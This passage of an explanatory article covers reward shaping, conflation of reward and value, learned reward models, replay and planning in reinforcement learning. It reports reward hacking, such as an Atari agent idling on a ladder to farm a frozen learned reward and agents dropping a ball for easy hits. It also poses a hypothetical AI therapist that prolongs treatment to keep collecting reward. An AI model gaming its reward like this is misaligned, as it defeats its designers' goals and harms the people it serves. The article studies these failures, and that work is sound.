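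*Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, a follow-up by Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues, found more mixed results. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex also rose when the package moved closer, so it may reflect how surprising a change is rather than whether it is good or bad. The nucleus accumbens showed no significant response. In a second experiment with 40 people, the jumps changed both the distance to the package and the length of the whole journey. The researchers expected responses to both, but the medial prefrontal cortex responded only to changes in the whole journey.

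Some evidence also comes from mice that had to move an object to a reward zone and gradually learned to go by way of a corner. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* reports that 39.3% of the location-sensitive neurons in the mice's cortex represented the area around this waypoint, compared with 28.8% expected by chance. This suggests that the waypoint had become important to the mice, but it doesn't show that they found it rewarding.

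### Declining and interrupting a skill

The pseudo-reward for getting the key is the same whatever lies behind the door, so the key is an end within the skill. It remains a means for the agent as a whole only if the higher level can decline to start the skill or can interrupt it.

A higher level that can decline to start a skill may still be unable to stop one partway through. Suppose the key is 50 steps away, and the agent learns after 10 steps that the prize is gone. If the higher level can act only when a skill ends, the agent will walk the other 40 steps before it can reconsider. The h-DQN system had this limitation because it kept each goal until the goal was reached or the episode ended. Kulkarni and colleagues list the ability to stop a skill early among the features it still needed.

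Dietterich describes how an agent can avoid this by choosing again from the top of the hierarchy after every step. This can also improve behaviour when nothing has changed, since the agent no longer has to finish a skill that has stopped being the best choice. But the higher level then needs accurate values for every state along the way, not just those where skills start and stop. Learning these values takes more exploration, computation and memory.

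The higher level also needs suitable skills to choose from. In another of Dietterich's examples, a robot has one skill for leaving the left room and another for the right room, where the goal is. The designer mistakenly defines success for the second skill as either reaching the goal or leaving the room. From most places in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves, re-enters and leaves again forever. The higher level can't prevent this, because every available skill leads back into the loop.

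Control can also move away from the higher level. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* models addiction with several levels of decision-making that compete according to their uncertainty, much like the two systems in Daw and colleagues' account. In a simulation, control gradually passed from the higher levels to the lower ones. An agent like this could still have an accurate value for a skill at the top of its hierarchy, but that value would influence its behavior less and less.

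The higher level is often just a set of stored values or a trained policy. If it stops learning before someone removes the prize, the value of starting "fetch the key" stays at 8.1, and the agent keeps fetching the key instead of taking the side door. If the skill is flexible, the agent may even find its way around a wall to reach the key. To an observer, it would look much like an agent that wants the key for its own sake. But lowering the 8.1 to 0 would be enough to make it take the side door, even though the key would still be worth 10 within the skill.

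## When stored value is treated as reward

A stored value is a prediction, and learning corrects it to match the reward the agent receives. Ordinary learning never lowers the reward itself, so if someone copies the key's stored value of 9 into the reward function, the key keeps that value no matter how many empty rooms the agent finds.

Designers often pay for intermediate steps anyway, to speed up learning. Whether the key remains a means depends on how they pay.

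### Paying for progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this safely. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, written Φ (capital phi), and adds this payment to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, the designer can assign any potentials to states, but stored values are the natural choice. The agent then receives extra reward equal to the discounted stored value of the state it enters minus the stored value of the state it leaves.

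The payments cancel along a path. For an agent that walks from the start to the key and on to the door, they add up to

[γΦ(key) − Φ(start)] + γ[γΦ(door) − Φ(key)] = γ²Φ(door) − Φ(start)

The key's potential cancels out, as does the potential of every intermediate state on a longer path. If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(start) for every path from the start, so shaping cannot change how the paths rank. Paths that never end have the same total, because discounting shrinks the last term towards 0.

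Giving the agent the full stored value as reward on every arrival has a very different effect. Suppose again that the agent can wait at the key indefinitely and that the potentials are the corridor's true values of 8.1, 9 and 10. The table gives the discounted total for an agent standing at the key.

| From the key | Ordinary reward only | Plus the stored value on each arrival | Plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
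| Go on to the prize | 9 | 19 | 0 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 90 | −9 |

Potential-based shaping lowers the totals for going on and for waiting by 9, the key's own potential, so going on stays 9 ahead. Each step of waiting gives the agent a reward of −0.9, since 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. If the agent instead receives the full potential on each arrival, it can collect another 9 at every step by waiting, so it never leaves. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two schemes on a locomotion task and calls the second direct reward shaping.

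Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a bicycle example to illustrate the problem. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer instead rewards changes in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses the 3 that a step forward gained. The two steps then total −2, as they would without the added reward. The original problem occurred in a 1998 experiment, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

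Potentials can also be used to reward subgoals. In one of Ng and colleagues' test environments, which Klassen describes, an agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential rises with each flag. If the whole task takes about 20 steps, the first flag raises the potential from −18 to −14, so the agent receives a shaping reward of 4. By the time it reaches the goal, its shaping rewards add up to 18, whatever route it took. Unlike a pseudo-reward, which can change how a skill behaves, these shaping rewards do not change which route is best.

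Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely make more kinds of change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) works out the full set of harmless changes for a given task.

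### A head start that learning removes

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different starting values. It compares a learner that starts with ordinary values and receives shaping rewards with one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with each state's potential added to that state's values. If both have the same experiences, they change their values by the same amounts.

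Suppose a designer gives the key a potential of 4 and everything else 0, and the agent walks from the start to the door for the first time.

| Step | Error with shaping payments | Error with a starting value of 4 at the key |
|---|---|---|
| Start to key | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Key to door | −4 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

The learners' values always differ by the state's potential, which is the same for every action. The learners therefore behave identically as long as they choose actions by comparing their values, as almost all common methods do. Wiewiora proves this for Q-learning and notes that it extends to other TD methods.

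The effect of a starting value fades as the agent learns. If there is nothing behind the door and the learning rate is 0.5, the key's starting value of 4 falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5 on successive trips. If the designer instead gives a reward of 4 each time the agent reaches the key, the value of stepping to the key settles at 4. The starting value is a prediction that the agent can correct through experience, whereas the reward makes reaching the key a goal.

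The effect of a wrong potential fades only with further learning, so it can still do harm for a while. Wiewiora points out that if all starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to first find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In environments without randomness, high starting values avoid this, because the agent keeps trying actions whose values have not yet been lowered by experience.

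Psychologists similarly distinguish learned rewards from built-in ones. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews evidence that a signal an animal has learned to associate with food stops reinforcing behaviour if food no longer follows it. The chance to explore stays rewarding without any such pairing. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built the reward for exploring into these animals because exploring helped their ancestors reproduce. If they are right, the animals value exploration for its own sake.

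### A small credit for the means

Marklund and colleagues used a three-state environment to prove their result about mixing value into reward. In each state, the agent can move or stay.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
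| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

A policy's score is its average reward per step over unlimited time, without discounting. Suppose M is 20 and ε, the chance of leaving the common state, is 0.01. In each cycle, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 19 every 102 steps, an average of about 0.19 per step, the highest possible.

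Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives +1 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal. Under this reward, always moving earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can have. Any mistaken reward above about 0.2 would also make the agent stay.

Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

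(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The degree of conflation β (beta) is greater than 0 and at most 1. Because rewards are not discounted, value here means the total reward the agent can expect from a state above the agent's long-run average. If we set the common state's value to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.6 and the terminal goal 19.8. These values are almost equal, although the goals' true rewards are −1 and 20.

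| Degree of conflation | Credit for the instrumental goal | What the agent does | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Keeps moving | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | Keeps moving | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 |
| 1 | 18.6 | Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 |

In this example the switch comes at a degree of about 0.06. The first of their three theorems is that no fixed degree is safe. However small it is, a large enough M and a small enough ε make staying at the instrumental goal the best policy under the faulty reward.

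The paper identifies two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. Some states must offer high reward that the agent can't collect often, and others must have high value and be easy to revisit but bring much less reward than average. If either condition fails, the same mistake can be harmless. For instance, with ε at 0.5, the agent reaches the terminal goal every four steps on average. Crediting the instrumental goal with +1 changes nothing in this case, because moving earns 5.25 per step under the faulty reward and staying earns only 1.

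The theorem covers only this three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for real reward functions, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two conditions are therefore good reason for caution in larger environments, though the result is unproven there.

One of their hypothetical examples is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion briefly at first, then for longer. A reward function that rewards short periods of resistance could lead the system to keep asking for them indefinitely, since a cured patient would leave and the reward would end.

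### How human choices put value into reward

Designers can make this mistake when they write a reward function by hand, but Marklund and colleagues focus mainly on reward functions that a program learns from people's choices. In the usual method, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A network called a reward model then learns to assign rewards that explain the choices. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips.

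People also consider where a clip is heading. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a grid with treasure in one corner. If two clips both end before the robot reaches the treasure, the robot has earned nothing in either, so by the method's assumption a person should have no preference between them. A real person would probably choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure.

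Suppose the first clip ends in a state with a value of 3 and the second in a state with a value of 1. If the person's choices depend on rewards plus the value of the final state, a standard formula for noisy choices predicts that the person will pick the first clip 88% of the time. The reward model has no separate term for value, so it fits the 88% by giving the first clip's final state a reward 2 higher than the second's.

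The second theorem shows that this happens throughout the environment. The learned reward equals value plus a constant if people compare single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is enough data. This is conflation of degree 1. According to the third theorem, an agent that maximises such a reward in the three-state environment always averages −1, provided that M is above a threshold, which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. The trip to the terminal goal carries a penalty of 1, so almost any terminal goal worth pursuing is enough to trap the agent.

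With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value. Van Roy describes an alternative, from earlier work with Marklund, that learns reward and value as separate functions from the same choices. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly, and their first theorem implies that even a small amount of value left in the learned reward could matter.

Knox and colleagues studied a learned reward that reflects how much worse an action is than the best available one. If the reward matches this quantity exactly, maximising it leaves the best policy unchanged. The combined shaping and ordinary rewards in the corridor are an example, at 0 for going on and −0.9 for waiting. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this quantity.

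### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Marklund and colleagues take their main real example from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. At every step there, it could collect the learned reward for being near the key, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. Van Roy credits the case to a 2017 study but describes the same behaviour.

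Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, using a reward model that learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. Normally, the reward model kept receiving new comparisons while the agent trained. They also froze a finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the predicted reward then rose over time while the true score collapsed.

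The ladder meets both conditions for vulnerability, but it is less clear that human foresight caused the failure. In most of the experiments, a program compared the clips using the true game score. The frozen models probably came from such runs, since the researchers chose the best of several runs and had only one per game with human labels. A program that compares scores would not prefer a clip just because the agent is near the key. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the failure occurred because the models were imprecise about when a reward arrived. In some runs, the researchers also labelled an expert player's clips as better than the agent's, which may have led the models to assign reward to the steps an expert takes on the way to a reward.

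Their experiments with human labels are better evidence that people's choices can turn a means into an end. In Pong and Breakout, people prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In other games, people favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

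Persistent exploitation appeared only with frozen reward models. When the comparisons continued during training, the person or program making them could mark the new behaviour as bad soon after it became common. A learned reward that people keep correcting is therefore closer to a stored value than to a fixed goal, although the corrections come from outside the agent.

### When extra rewards help

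Paying for a means can also improve an agent's true performance. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated an animal in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal could not eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step. Its evolutionary fitness was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry, so water contributed only by making it possible to eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on animals that learned by Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. This one led to the highest fitness:

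| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal received 0.04 less reward per step if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on hunger included this kind of penalty. But the penalty had to be within a narrow range. Some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the animals didn't eat often enough.

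At the right size, the penalty doesn't trap the animal at the water. Staying there brings −0.01 per step, while each meal brings at least 0.5. Food is available whenever the animal isn't thirsty, so the high reward is not rare, whereas it is rare in Marklund and colleagues' environment. The researchers also chose the reward function by measuring true fitness with this learner, which would have exposed a trap. In principle, Q-learning can eventually discover the value of water from a reward for eating alone, but the animal's lifetime is limited, so the penalty helps.

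Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found that the benefit of an added reward depends on the agent's limitations. A simulated bird hunted worms that appeared at the ends of three corridors. It planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and the researchers could add a reward for actions it hadn't taken recently. The extra reward made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, which acted at random regardless. It also didn't help a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, which was far enough to find any worm. It helped birds between these extremes a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would never benefit from a reward that differs from its designer's.

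Both findings can hold in the same environment. Suppose a planner in our corridor can take the side door for a reward of 5 or go for the prize, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step that ends at the key. The table gives the true discounted reward the planner earns from the start.

| How far the planner looks ahead | No extra reward | Bonus of 3 at the key | True values used for shaping |
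|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Three steps or more | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

Without the bonus, a planner that looks two steps ahead can't see the prize from its starting position, so it takes the side door. The bonus draws it to the key, where it can see the prize. A planner that looks three steps ahead can find the prize without the bonus. With the bonus, it calculates at the key that waiting one step and then going on is worth 3 + 8.1 = 11.1, while going on at once is worth 9. It therefore waits, and because it faces the same choice after each wait, it never leaves.

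Shaping with the true values works for both planners, but it requires knowing those values first. Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) also shows that some limited agents earn less with even the best shaping rewards than they would with another reward function.

The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged also doesn't prevent outdated potentials from misleading a planner with a limited horizon. If the prize disappears but the potentials stay at 8.1, 9 and 10, a planner that looks fewer than seven steps ahead will still enter the corridor, even if it knows the room is empty. The agent loses the door's potential of 10 only when it leaves the door, and a short-sighted planner can always postpone leaving until after its plan ends.

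## Keeping stored values up to date

An agent with a model of its surroundings can correct its stored values by simulating new trips instead of making them. In our corridor, an ordinary TD learner made five useless trips before it took the side door. With a model, it could make only the first and simulate the other four.

### Learning from imagined steps

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a method of this kind called Dyna. The agent learns a world model from its own experience and repeats this cycle:

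1. Take a real step and update the stored values with the TD rule.
2. Record in the model where the action led and what reward it brought.
3. Pick a state and an action, look up the predicted result in the model, and apply the same TD rule to it. Do this k times.

Suppose the agent has just made its first empty trip. Its stored values are 8.1 for entering the corridor, 9 for the key and 5 for the door, and its model now records that the room is empty. If it imagines complete trips from the start, the value of entering drops below the side door's 5 at the tenth imagined step, so the agent makes only one useless trip.

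Sutton tested Dyna in a maze of 54 squares with a reward only at the goal. An agent that took 100 imagined steps per real step had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through its second trip, an agent without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal.

He then changed the maze during training, with the agents taking 10 imagined steps for each real one. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, two versions of Dyna based on Q-learning found the new path within about 800 steps. A version with a separate policy earned almost no further reward, presumably because its policy still strongly favoured the old path.

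In another test, he opened a shortcut and left the old path as it was. Only one version found the shortcut, because it received a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The other agents' models did not include the shortcut, so imagined practice could not reveal it. The bonus slightly reduced performance, since the agent sometimes made worse moves just to check them.

Dyna performs k extra updates for every real step and needs memory to store its model. Russek and colleagues note that an agent without enough spare time for these updates behaves like an ordinary model-free learner.

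The states the agent imagines also matter. In tests by Wan and colleagues, a planner that updated one randomly chosen state per real step adapted when a distant reward changed, but one that updated only its current state did not.

### Updating first where change matters

The corridor agent needed ten imagined steps because it began each imagined trip at the start, where there was nothing to correct yet. If it works backward from the door, six are enough.

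Prioritized sweeping automatically finds a good order for updating states. In Moore and Atkeson's *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent keeps a world model, a list of the states that lead to each state, and a queue of states to update. After each real step, the agent puts the state it just left at the top of the queue. It then takes the top state, recalculates its value from the model and measures how much the value changed. Each state that leads to the updated state gets a priority equal to the size of the change multiplied by the probability of that transition. The agent repeats this process until the queue is empty or it has made a set number of updates.

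In our corridor, the door's value falls from 10 to 0 if the model records only the latest visit. This moves the key to the top of the queue, and when the key's value falls to 0, the start moves to the top. Three updates correct all three values because each update recalculates a value in full instead of moving it halfway to the new value.

Moore and Atkeson compared prioritized sweeping with TD learning and with a method that recalculated everything after each observation. The task was to predict where a random walk through 500 states would end. After 300 seconds of computing, the average error was 0.079 for TD learning, 0.23 for full recalculation and 0.021 for prioritized sweeping. Full recalculation used each observation well but was too slow to process many of them.

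Prioritized sweeping's advantage over Dyna depended on the size of the problem. In a maze with 4,528 states, prioritized sweeping needed 59,000 observations before 98% of its decisions were optimal, compared with 245,000 for the best version of Dyna. In a maze with 117 states, it needed 1,200, while one version of Dyna needed 500.

Prioritized sweeping responds quickly to a change only if the agent's model also changes quickly. Moore and Atkeson estimate the probability of each transition out of a state using every time the agent has left that state. Suppose our agent averages rewards in the same way and has found the prize on 100 trips. After one empty trip, its model predicts a reward of 9.9, so the stored values barely change and the states further back get a low priority. The agent would need 63 empty trips before it preferred the side door, while an ordinary TD learner with a learning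 rate of 0.5 needs only five.

### Searching again over old experience

MuZero's training data include the results of past searches, which become outdated as its network improves. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called Reanalyse for updating them. MuZero runs new tree searches on situations from its stored experience, using its current network, and trains the network to predict the new searches' choices. An early version in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) used new searches for 80% of its policy updates.

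This requires a whole search for each new target but greatly reduces the need for new experience. Schrittwieser and colleagues held computation constant and varied the number of frames the program played across 57 Atari games. The median score was 1,332% of human performance with 2 billion frames and 1,006% with 200 million. With 20 million frames, when 99.5% of the targets came from old experience, it was still 127%. In a separate test on 46 games, the program learned entirely from another agent's recorded play and did at least as well as that agent in 44 of them.

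*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the program reuses the original observations and actions but updates what the network learns from them. The rewards also come from the recording, so if a stored trip through our corridor ends with a prize of 10, the network keeps learning that the room contains a prize, and a new search will again recommend fetching the key. Reanalyse can correct a poor conclusion drawn from old evidence, but it can't detect that the evidence is out of date. The error shrinks as newer trips replace the old ones in storage.

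### Which memories are worth replaying

Prioritized sweeping puts the largest changes in value first, but a large change may have no effect on what the agent does. Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that the best memory to replay is the one that adds most to future reward. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, explain that this benefit is the product of two factors:

benefit of an update = gain × need

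Gain is the extra reward the agent can expect from each visit to a state because the update improves its choice there. Need is the number of times the agent expects to visit that state, with later visits discounted. The table gives three possible updates for an agent at the start of our corridor. The agent rarely visits the cellar.

| Update | Gain | Need | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the value of entering from 8.1 to 0, so the agent takes the side door | 5 | 1 | 5 |
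| Correct a bad choice in the cellar | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Lower the value of entering from 8.1 to 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last update makes the stored value more accurate but doesn't change the agent's choice, so it has no benefit. An agent that follows this rule perfectly when allocating replay will therefore leave some stale values unchanged, such as the corridor's 8.1 when the side door is worth 9.

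Mattar and Daw developed the theory to explain replay in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. While a rat rests, cells there that normally fire when it is in particular places often fire in rapid sequences that correspond to routes through its surroundings. According to Antonov and Dayan, the theory explains many patterns in what routes animals and people replay.

One limitation of the theory as a practical method is that an agent would have to work out the result of each possible update before choosing one. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* presents a method that avoids this by choosing which memories to replay based on the environment's layout and how often the agent has had each experience, with only a small loss in learning.

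Second, the theory assumes the agent knows its environment. Antonov and Dayan extend it to uncertain environments. In their example, one slot machine is known to pay out 51% of the time, while another has an expected rate of 50% but its true rate is very uncertain. The original theory favours the known machine. Their version also counts what the agent could learn from the other machine and exploit later, so it can favour replay that leads the agent to try it. In a changing world, such exploration could also reveal that a stored value is out of date.

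### Rest and revised choices in people

People also seem to update stored values between decisions. Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), had students choose between two pictures, A and B, each leading to a different second screen. The students first learned which screen followed each picture, and then learned that A paid 2 cents and B paid 1. Next, they started directly on the second screens and found that B's screen paid up to 25 cents and A's paid at most 2. Finally, they chose between A and B ten more times without seeing the results.

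Some students also had to count tones while they learned about the second screens, which left them less able to think about the consequences for their first choice. The table gives the results of two experiments, with 119 and 106 students.

| Condition | Chose B before | Chose B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No counting | 12% | 56% |
| Counting | 11% | 41% |
| Counting, then no rest | 12% | 40% |
| Counting, then three minutes' rest with music | 11% | 54% |

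The students never went from B to the 25 cents during the rewarded phases, so a learner that stored only values would have had no reason to switch. Resting gave them no new information but still increased switching to B, as expected if people use spare time to update stored values. In two further experiments, students who counted tones during the final choices were just as likely to switch as those who did not, which suggests that they had done most of the updating beforehand.

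In the final choices, the students earned money only for the first step, so each switch to B cost them a cent. Gershman and colleagues argue that a pure planner would have kept choosing A. The students seem to have updated B's stored value because of where it usually led, and then relied on that value when B no longer led there. Updating a stored value can therefore make a means more attractive in a situation where it is useless. However, the instructions for most of the experiments left some room for confusion about the change in the final choices.

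*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018) looked for replay directly by scanning the brains of 24 people. They played a thief who chose between two rooms and then between two places to search for money. In half of the rounds, the best room changed while participants practised only the second choice. This practice included three 30-second rests. The two choices always appeared with different types of picture, one with a face and the other with a scene, so the researchers could look for brain activity related to the first choice during the rests.

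People with stronger signs of replay were more likely to revise their first choice in rounds where the best room had changed (a correlation of 0.54), but not in the other rounds (−0.13). Replay was strongest during the first rest, when the new rewards were most surprising. These are correlations in a small group, so they don't prove that replay caused the revisions. Gershman and colleagues varied the amount of rest directly but didn't measure replay.

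Not all replay appears to serve this purpose. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After they learned the outcome, they tended to replay paths they had visited less often recently, which may help preserve memories. An updated value also need not affect what people do. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports such changes in how people rated their options but not in which ones they chose.

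### How often to refresh

An agent that can't tell when the world has changed could refresh its values at regular intervals. Suppose each refresh reduces the agent's reward by K, the world changes an average of h times per step, and a stale value reduces reward by L per step until the next refresh. If the agent refreshes every T steps, refreshing reduces its reward by an average of K/T per step.

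An interval contains hT changes on average. Each is equally likely to occur at any point, so the value stays stale for T/2 steps on average and the agent loses LT/2. Multiplying by hT and dividing by the length of the interval gives a loss of hLT/2 per step:

average cost per step = K/T + hLT/2

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2K / (hL))

With K = 50, h = 0.001 and L = 1, the best interval is about 316 steps.

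| Steps between refreshes | Cost of refreshing | Loss from stale values | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 316 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.316 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Because the interval depends on a square root, it changes proportionally less than the quantities under the root. If each refresh takes one hundredth of the resources, the agent should refresh only ten times as often.

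These numbers are illustrative. The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a constant rate, every change causes the same loss, and each refresh carries the same penalty and corrects the values completely. It also assumes that the agent gets no warning of a change. With a warning, the agent could refresh only when necessary, for a penalty of 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 per step.

The formula is also accurate only if changes are rare enough that a second one seldom occurs before the next refresh. Otherwise it counts the same loss twice, because a second change does not raise the loss above L per step. Correcting for this raises the best interval in the example from 316 steps to about 355. A refreshed value stays correct for 1,000 steps on average and prevents a loss of 1 per step during that time. If the refresh itself causes a loss of more than 1,000, the agent does better never to refresh,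 even though its stored value will eventually become stale and stay that way.

Experiments with simulated agents support the basic trade-off. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) placed agents in a simple grid world where opportunities to score points appeared and disappeared. "Bold" agents finished their current plan before they reconsidered, while "cautious" agents reconsidered as often as possible. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time deliberating, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly. Similarly, in the formula, the best interval rises from 316 steps to 1,000 if changes become ten times rarer.

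### What can defeat a refresh

A refresh can make stored values worse if the world model is wrong. Suppose our agent has found the room empty and lowered the door's value to 5, but its model still predicts a prize of 10 because it trained mostly on old trips. Ten imagined visits to the room then raise the door's value back to 9.995, undoing what the agent learned from real experience.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that deleting old experience near each new observation helps with this, but the agent has to know which memories are nearby. Their agents learned this from random movement at the start of training and did not update it afterwards. The researchers caution that random movement may not cover enough of a more complex environment. The agent might also delete the wrong memories if a new wall separated two places that used to be close.

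An accurate world model doesn't help if the agent gets reward for the means themselves. If a designer rewards the agent for waiting at the key, every refresh will give waiting the same high value, whether or not there is a prize behind the door. To correct that value, someone has to change the reward.

An agent with frozen weights cannot store a refreshed value. If developers update the agent only with each new release, T is the time between releases. With one change every 1,000 steps and a release every 100,000 steps, a stored value would be stale about 99% of the time under the assumptions above. The agent can still plan from current information before it acts. For example, a language model can read in its instructions that the prize is gone. But the agent has to repeat this for every decision, and it returns to the old value whenever the information is missing.

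## Whether more capable agents rely less on stored values

A more capable agent can usually plan faster and with a better model of the world, so it may need stored values less. But it can also store more accurate values, which leaves less for planning to improve. Both effects appear in Keramati and colleagues' rule, where an agent plans only if the information it would gain is worth more than the reward it gives up by taking time to plan. The table uses the earlier example of an agent with stored values of 10 and 8 for two actions, where only the 10 is uncertain.

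| Agent | Value of information | Reward given up by planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 1.5 | 0.064 | 0.1 | Look up |
| The same, but planning is ten times faster | 0.064 | 0.01 | Plan |
| Planning is ten times faster and the standard deviation is 0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.01 | Look up |

The second agent plans because it can do so faster, but the third goes back to using its stored values because they have become so reliable. More capable agents also tend to earn more reward per second, so they give up more reward for each second they spend planning.

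Extra computing power also does little to extend an exhaustive search. With 35 possible moves at each step, as in chess, a thousand times more computation adds only about two steps. Practical searches get further by ignoring most moves, but they need stored values or policies to decide which ones to ignore. And people give more capable agents longer tasks, so the part of a task beyond the agent's planning may not shrink.

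### Share, accuracy and override

The share of choices an agent makes from storage doesn't determine how often it goes wrong. That also depends on how many of its stored answers are wrong, and on how often it overrides a wrong one. If we assume that planned choices are always right, then

bad choices = share from storage × share of stored answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers not overridden

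The numbers in this table are invented to show how the three can pull in different directions.

| | From storage | Stored answers wrong | Not overridden | Bad choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable agent | 60% | 10% | 50% | 3.0% |
| More capable agent | 90% | 2% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Less capable agent, after a change in the world | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9.0% |
| More capable agent, after the same change | 90% | 30% | 50% | 13.5% |
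| The same, with better override | 90% | 30% | 20% | 5.4% |

In a stable world, the more capable agent relies more on stored answers and still makes fewer bad choices. After a change that makes 30% of the stored answers wrong, it does worse than the less capable agent unless it has also become better at overriding them.

### A planner's choices from a model-free learner

Some agents learn to behave like planners without a built-in planner. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes an early example, a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next. A model-free algorithm trained the network's weights on a version of the two-step task in which planning helps more than usual. The weights stayed fixed during testing, so the network could adapt to new rewards only through its activity. It performed at chance when the researchers withheld the reward from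 its input.

With the reward in its input, the network chose as a planner would. In the version of the task with spaceships, the two ways of choosing differ only after a rare flight:

| Last flight | Treasure | A planner tends to | A learner with stored values tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the usual planet | Yes | Choose the same spaceship | Choose the same spaceship |
| To the usual planet | No | Switch | Switch |
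| To the other planet | Yes | Switch | Choose the same spaceship |
| To the other planet | No | Choose the same spaceship | Switch |

"Planning" here means a pattern of choices, which a network could produce without actually planning. After enough training on the same task, it could store the four entries in the third column and look up the right one after each flight. The result shows that model-free training can produce planner-like behaviour, but not how the network produces it.

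The same problem affects tests of language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the two-step task for 20 rounds at a time and concluded that the model used a deliberate, model-based approach. *CogBench* (2024) uses the same task to score language models for "model-basedness". These models may have read about the task, which is well known in psychology.

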